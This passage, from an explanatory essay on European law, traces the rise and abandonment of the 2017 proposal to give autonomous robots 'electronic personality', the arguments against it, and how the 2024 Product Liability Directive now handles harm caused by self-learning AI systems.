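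The comparison with companies leaves a difficulty, because companies have some protection under human rights law. The first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights, for example, protects the possessions of "every natural or legal person". If electronic persons counted as legal persons under the protocol, a robot's fund might have a claim to the same protection. A legislature would therefore have to state which rights it was granting and which it was withholding, and item (f) does not state either.

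## The case against, and what EU liability law did instead

The Legal Affairs Committee had expert advice against electronic personality before it voted. It had commissioned a study, *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, from Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois. Nevejans (2016) called the idea "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate". She was commenting on Delvaux's draft, in which electronic persons still had "specific rights and obligations".

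Nevejans's main argument began from the fact that a company can act in law only because human beings represent it. If a human being also represented the robot, she wrote, the electronic person would be an elaborate and pointless fiction. If nobody did, the robot would have to take part in legal life by itself, which she thought impossible for a machine without consciousness or a will of its own.

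The first half of this argument would also count against legal personality for companies. Human beings stand behind every company, but its separate personality is still useful because it protects the shareholders' money from the company's debts. A robot's fund could protect its contributors in the same way, whether or not that is a good idea.

Nevejans also asked which rights would come with the status. In her examples, a robot with a right to life might refuse to cross a dangerous zone, and a care robot might demand a salary before looking after an elderly person, so nobody would buy such machines. The draft's open-ended reference to "specific rights" gave these examples some basis, but they barely apply to the final text, which dropped the phrase.

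Nevejans's most practical point was that if the aim was to compensate victims, insurance would work far better, perhaps combined with a compensation fund. Delvaux's draft already listed both. Nevejans also suggested that designers and producers should be liable for faults in design or production, and owners or users for damage that a robot caused in use or while still learning. The cyclist whom the delivery robot knocked down could therefore sue its owner. She thought the Product Liability Directive could cover poor warnings and inadequate safety systems, which was a more generous reading than Parliament later gave in its recitals. But she accepted that the cause of an accident might be hard to establish when a robot teaches itself, and that finding the party ultimately responsible would still be difficult even under strict liability.

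Parliament kept item (f) anyway, as Out-Law pointed out after the vote.

### The open letter of 2018

Nevejans tried again in spring 2018, while the Commission was drafting its first strategy on artificial intelligence. In her call for signatures, *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*, she wrote that she had modelled the letter on one of Elon Musk's and already had more than 100 signatories.

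Reports of the final number of signatories vary because the letter stayed open and some reporters used old figures. Gizmodo counted 156 signatories from 14 countries, and UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* gives 220. By 8 June there were 257, according to RENFORCE's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), a Utrecht University blog post whose author had just signed. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group that had signed the letter, published the link so that others could add their names, which appeared only after moderation. TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018) still gave 156 on 18 May.

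The signatories wanted EU rules on robots but rejected item (f), beginning with its premise. In their view, Parliament had justified electronic persons by claiming that nobody could prove liability for the acts of self-learning robots. They blamed this claim on science fiction and an "overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots".

Parliament had not gone quite that far. In its recitals, it found the traditional rules insufficient but conceded that a human could be strictly liable. Parliament also meant item (f) for "the long run", so the limits of the robots on sale in 2018 were not a conclusive objection to it. AI systems have since become far more capable.

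A better version of the argument accepts that robots are unpredictable but holds that victims still have someone to sue. Kate Darling, a robot ethicist who had not signed the letter, pointed out to Gizmodo that cats also make their own decisions, and the law does not hold them liable for what they do. The same goes for children. Under some national laws, parents must pay for the damage a child causes unless they prove they could not have prevented it.

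RENFORCE raises a related problem with the word "autonomous", which item (f) uses to identify the robots that would qualify. Parliament defined autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out "independently of external control or influence". Even the Game of Life, a computer simulation that follows a few fixed rules, takes decisions on a loose reading of this definition, while a strict reading excludes every robot because building a robot is itself an external influence on it.

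### Three models that do not fit

The signatories went on to argue that the law had no suitable model for an electronic person. They considered three.

The signatories wrote that if a robot's legal status were modelled on that of a natural person, the robot would hold human rights, including rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, which would breach the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. This is the weakest part of the letter, because Parliament had not proposed to treat robots as natural persons. Delvaux made much the same complaint in her answer. James Hughes, a sociologist at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, told Gizmodo that it was circular to claim that giving a robot human rights would violate human rights, and that future robots might deserve some.

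The next objection addresses the comparison with companies that Parliament's supporters made. A company has human beings behind it to represent and direct it, the signatories wrote, "And this is not the case for a robot." A legislature can provide representation by appointing someone, as New Zealand did when it made the Whanganui River a legal person. Direction is harder, because the robots in item (f) decide for themselves, and a judgment against one of them might not affect anyone able to improve its behaviour.

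This objection is also hard to reconcile with Nevejans's own study, in which she considered an electronic person pointless if there was a human behind it. Delvaux insisted that there would be a human behind it.

The third model was the trust, an arrangement in English law under which a trustee holds property for somebody else's benefit. The signatories objected that trusts are complex, need specialist skills, would not settle who is liable and would still require a human trustee. Needing a human trustee is hardly a defect if the purpose is to keep money safe for accident victims. An easier solution might be for a trustee to hold the fund without the robot becoming a person.

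Even if all three objections were sound, they would not rule out a fourth model made for the purpose, and item (f) asked for a "specific" status. The International Court of Justice recognized a similarly specific status in 1949, when it found that the United Nations was a legal person but not a state. The UN did not have all the rights of a state, because the rights of such a body depend on its purposes.

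It is less clear whether the EU could create a new kind of person. Parliament had asked for legislation under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws for the internal market. RENFORCE describes a seminar in Utrecht where the EU lawyer Sybe de Vries questioned whether this power covered giving robots legal personality. Who counts as a person is a basic question of national civil law, and no member state had laws recognising electronic persons that the EU could harmonise.

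### A robot that shields its maker

Darling's other objection was that electronic personality "sets the wrong incentives for manufacturers". Suppose a robot has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that costs €1 million, and a better sensor costing €4,000 a year would halve that risk. The sensor would prevent an average of €5,000 of harm a year (0.5% of €1 million), so a manufacturer that had to pay for the whole accident would fit it.

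Now suppose the robot is the only debtor and has a fund of €100,000, which is all the manufacturer can lose. The sensor still costs €4,000 but saves the manufacturer an average of only €500 a year, so the manufacturer leaves it out and the public bears the extra risk. The fund would have to exceed €800,000 before the sensor paid for itself.

Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it arises with any defendant that cannot pay for all the harm it might do. Electronic personality would let a manufacturer create such defendants deliberately, one per robot, and assign the most dangerous work to the ones with the least money.

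Courts could not be relied on to undo the arrangement. Legal scholars who oppose electronic personality cite the International Tin Council, which a group of states had set up to support the price of tin. The price collapsed in 1985, and the council could not pay its debts. Its creditors sued the member states, which together had plenty of money, but in 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the debts belonged to the council alone. The judges had no precedent for making the members of such an unusual legal person pay its debts. Courts rarely pierce the corporate veil even for ordinary companies.

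This objection has two limits. It applies with full force only if the robot would be liable instead of the human defendants, which the resolution leaves open. A manufacturer can also already get some of the same protection by placing each robot in its own subsidiary, although it normally remains liable for defects in the products it makes.

Supporters can reply that a statute could set a minimum for the fund. Someone would also have to keep it topped up, because the money could otherwise be gone by the time of an accident, especially if the fund made investments, as Delvaux's draft allowed.

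Compulsory insurance is the simpler safeguard. An insurer that covered the whole €1 million would expect to pay out €10,000 a year without the sensor and €5,000 with it. If the premium reflected the difference, whoever paid it would have a reason to want the sensor. But the insurer might have to guess the risk for a new type of robot with no accident record.

But the same insurance policy works just as well if the manufacturer or owner holds it, and a victim whose losses exceed the cover may still have a solvent company to sue. Once the scheme includes enough insurance to answer the objection about incentives, it is hard to see what the robot's legal status adds for accident victims.

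### The Commission looks elsewhere

The Commission never proposed electronic persons. On 16 May 2017, according to the National Law Review, it responded to Parliament's resolution with plans affecting product liability and safety, certification and insurance for autonomous cars, and research funding. In April 2018 it published its AI strategy. That month, Commission officials who mapped the liability problems summarised the resolution as a call for updated civil liability rules and left the details to a new expert group.

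*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, gives the group's views, not the Commission's. The group concluded that autonomous systems did not need legal personality and that existing liability rules did not need rewriting, as Out-Law reported, but it recommended strict liability for AI systems that pose increased risks. It reasoned that existing people and organisations could and should answer for the harm. Giving an electronic person its own fund would in effect cap liability, and victims would then try to get around the cap by claiming against the people behind it.

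Agence Europe, in *Experts suggest that Commission should limit itself to 'adjustments'*, thought the Commission might well "turn a deaf ear" to Parliament's earlier request. In a 2020 study for the European Parliament, Bertolini criticised the expert group's report for not defining advanced technologies and for relying so much on national law that the rules would fragment between member states.

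Parliament itself then dropped the idea. In its resolution of 20 October 2020 on civil liability for AI, it said that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they cause is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them. Where nobody could trace the harm to a particular human decision, Parliament wanted the people who create, maintain or control the risk to be liable. Operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance.

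After Parliament dropped the idea of electronic persons, it still proposed to limit liability. It would have capped an operator's strict liability at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property. In paragraph 52 of its 2017 resolution, however, it had insisted that a victim's damages should not be lower just because a machine had caused the injury.

### The new Product Liability Directive

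In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives, one on defective products and one on fault-based claims involving AI. It did not turn Parliament's 2020 text into a proposal.

The first became Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive. It applies to products that go on sale or into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. If a state misses the deadline, a victim there cannot invoke the directive against a private manufacturer, but the courts must interpret national law in line with it as far as they can. Robots already on the market by then stay under the 1985 rules, so an injury in 2030 from a machine sold in 2025 could still raise the problems Parliament described in 2017.

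The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it comes inside a robot or separately. A company that develops an AI system is therefore strictly liable if a defect in the system injures someone. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. To decide this, a court must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after it goes on sale. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect had probably arisen after the sale. That defence is no longer available if the defect comes from software, updates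 or missing security updates within the manufacturer's control.

The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A victim with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes the defect. The court can also presume a defect or its link to the damage if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

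Under these rules, a delivery robot that learns to cut across a cycle lane is probably less safe than the public is entitled to expect. It no longer matters that the robot left the factory in good working order, as long as the manufacturer still controls the software. The cyclist can sue the manufacturer without showing that anyone was careless or could have foreseen the behaviour.

### What remains of the gap

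EU law still allows the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, which matters for robots that learn. Courts now judge this by the scientific and technical knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product. Member states may exclude the defence, but where they do not, courts will have to decide whether a manufacturer that knew its robot would keep learning can plead ignorance of what the robot learned.

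In the worked example, the pedestrian could claim for the full €300,000 of injuries, since the directive sets no cap. But it does not cover property used only for work, so the shopkeeper would have to rely on national law for most or all of the €150,000. The directive also does not require manufacturers to have insurance. If the manufacturer is insolvent and no other business in the supply chain is liable, member states may use a compensation scheme, but they need not have one.

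A larger omission is that the directive covers manufacturers, importers and certain other businesses in the supply chain, but not somebody who merely owns or operates a robot. The second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims sue operators by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. It stopped short of the strict liability that Parliament had wanted. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. A cyclist who wants to sue the delivery robot's owner therefore depends on national law, which in some countries still means proving that the owner was careless.

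The new directive does not cover the contract-making machines in recital AG, because it deals with injury, damaged property and lost data. If a shopping robot places an order that nobody expected, national contract law determines whether anyone has to pay the wholesaler.
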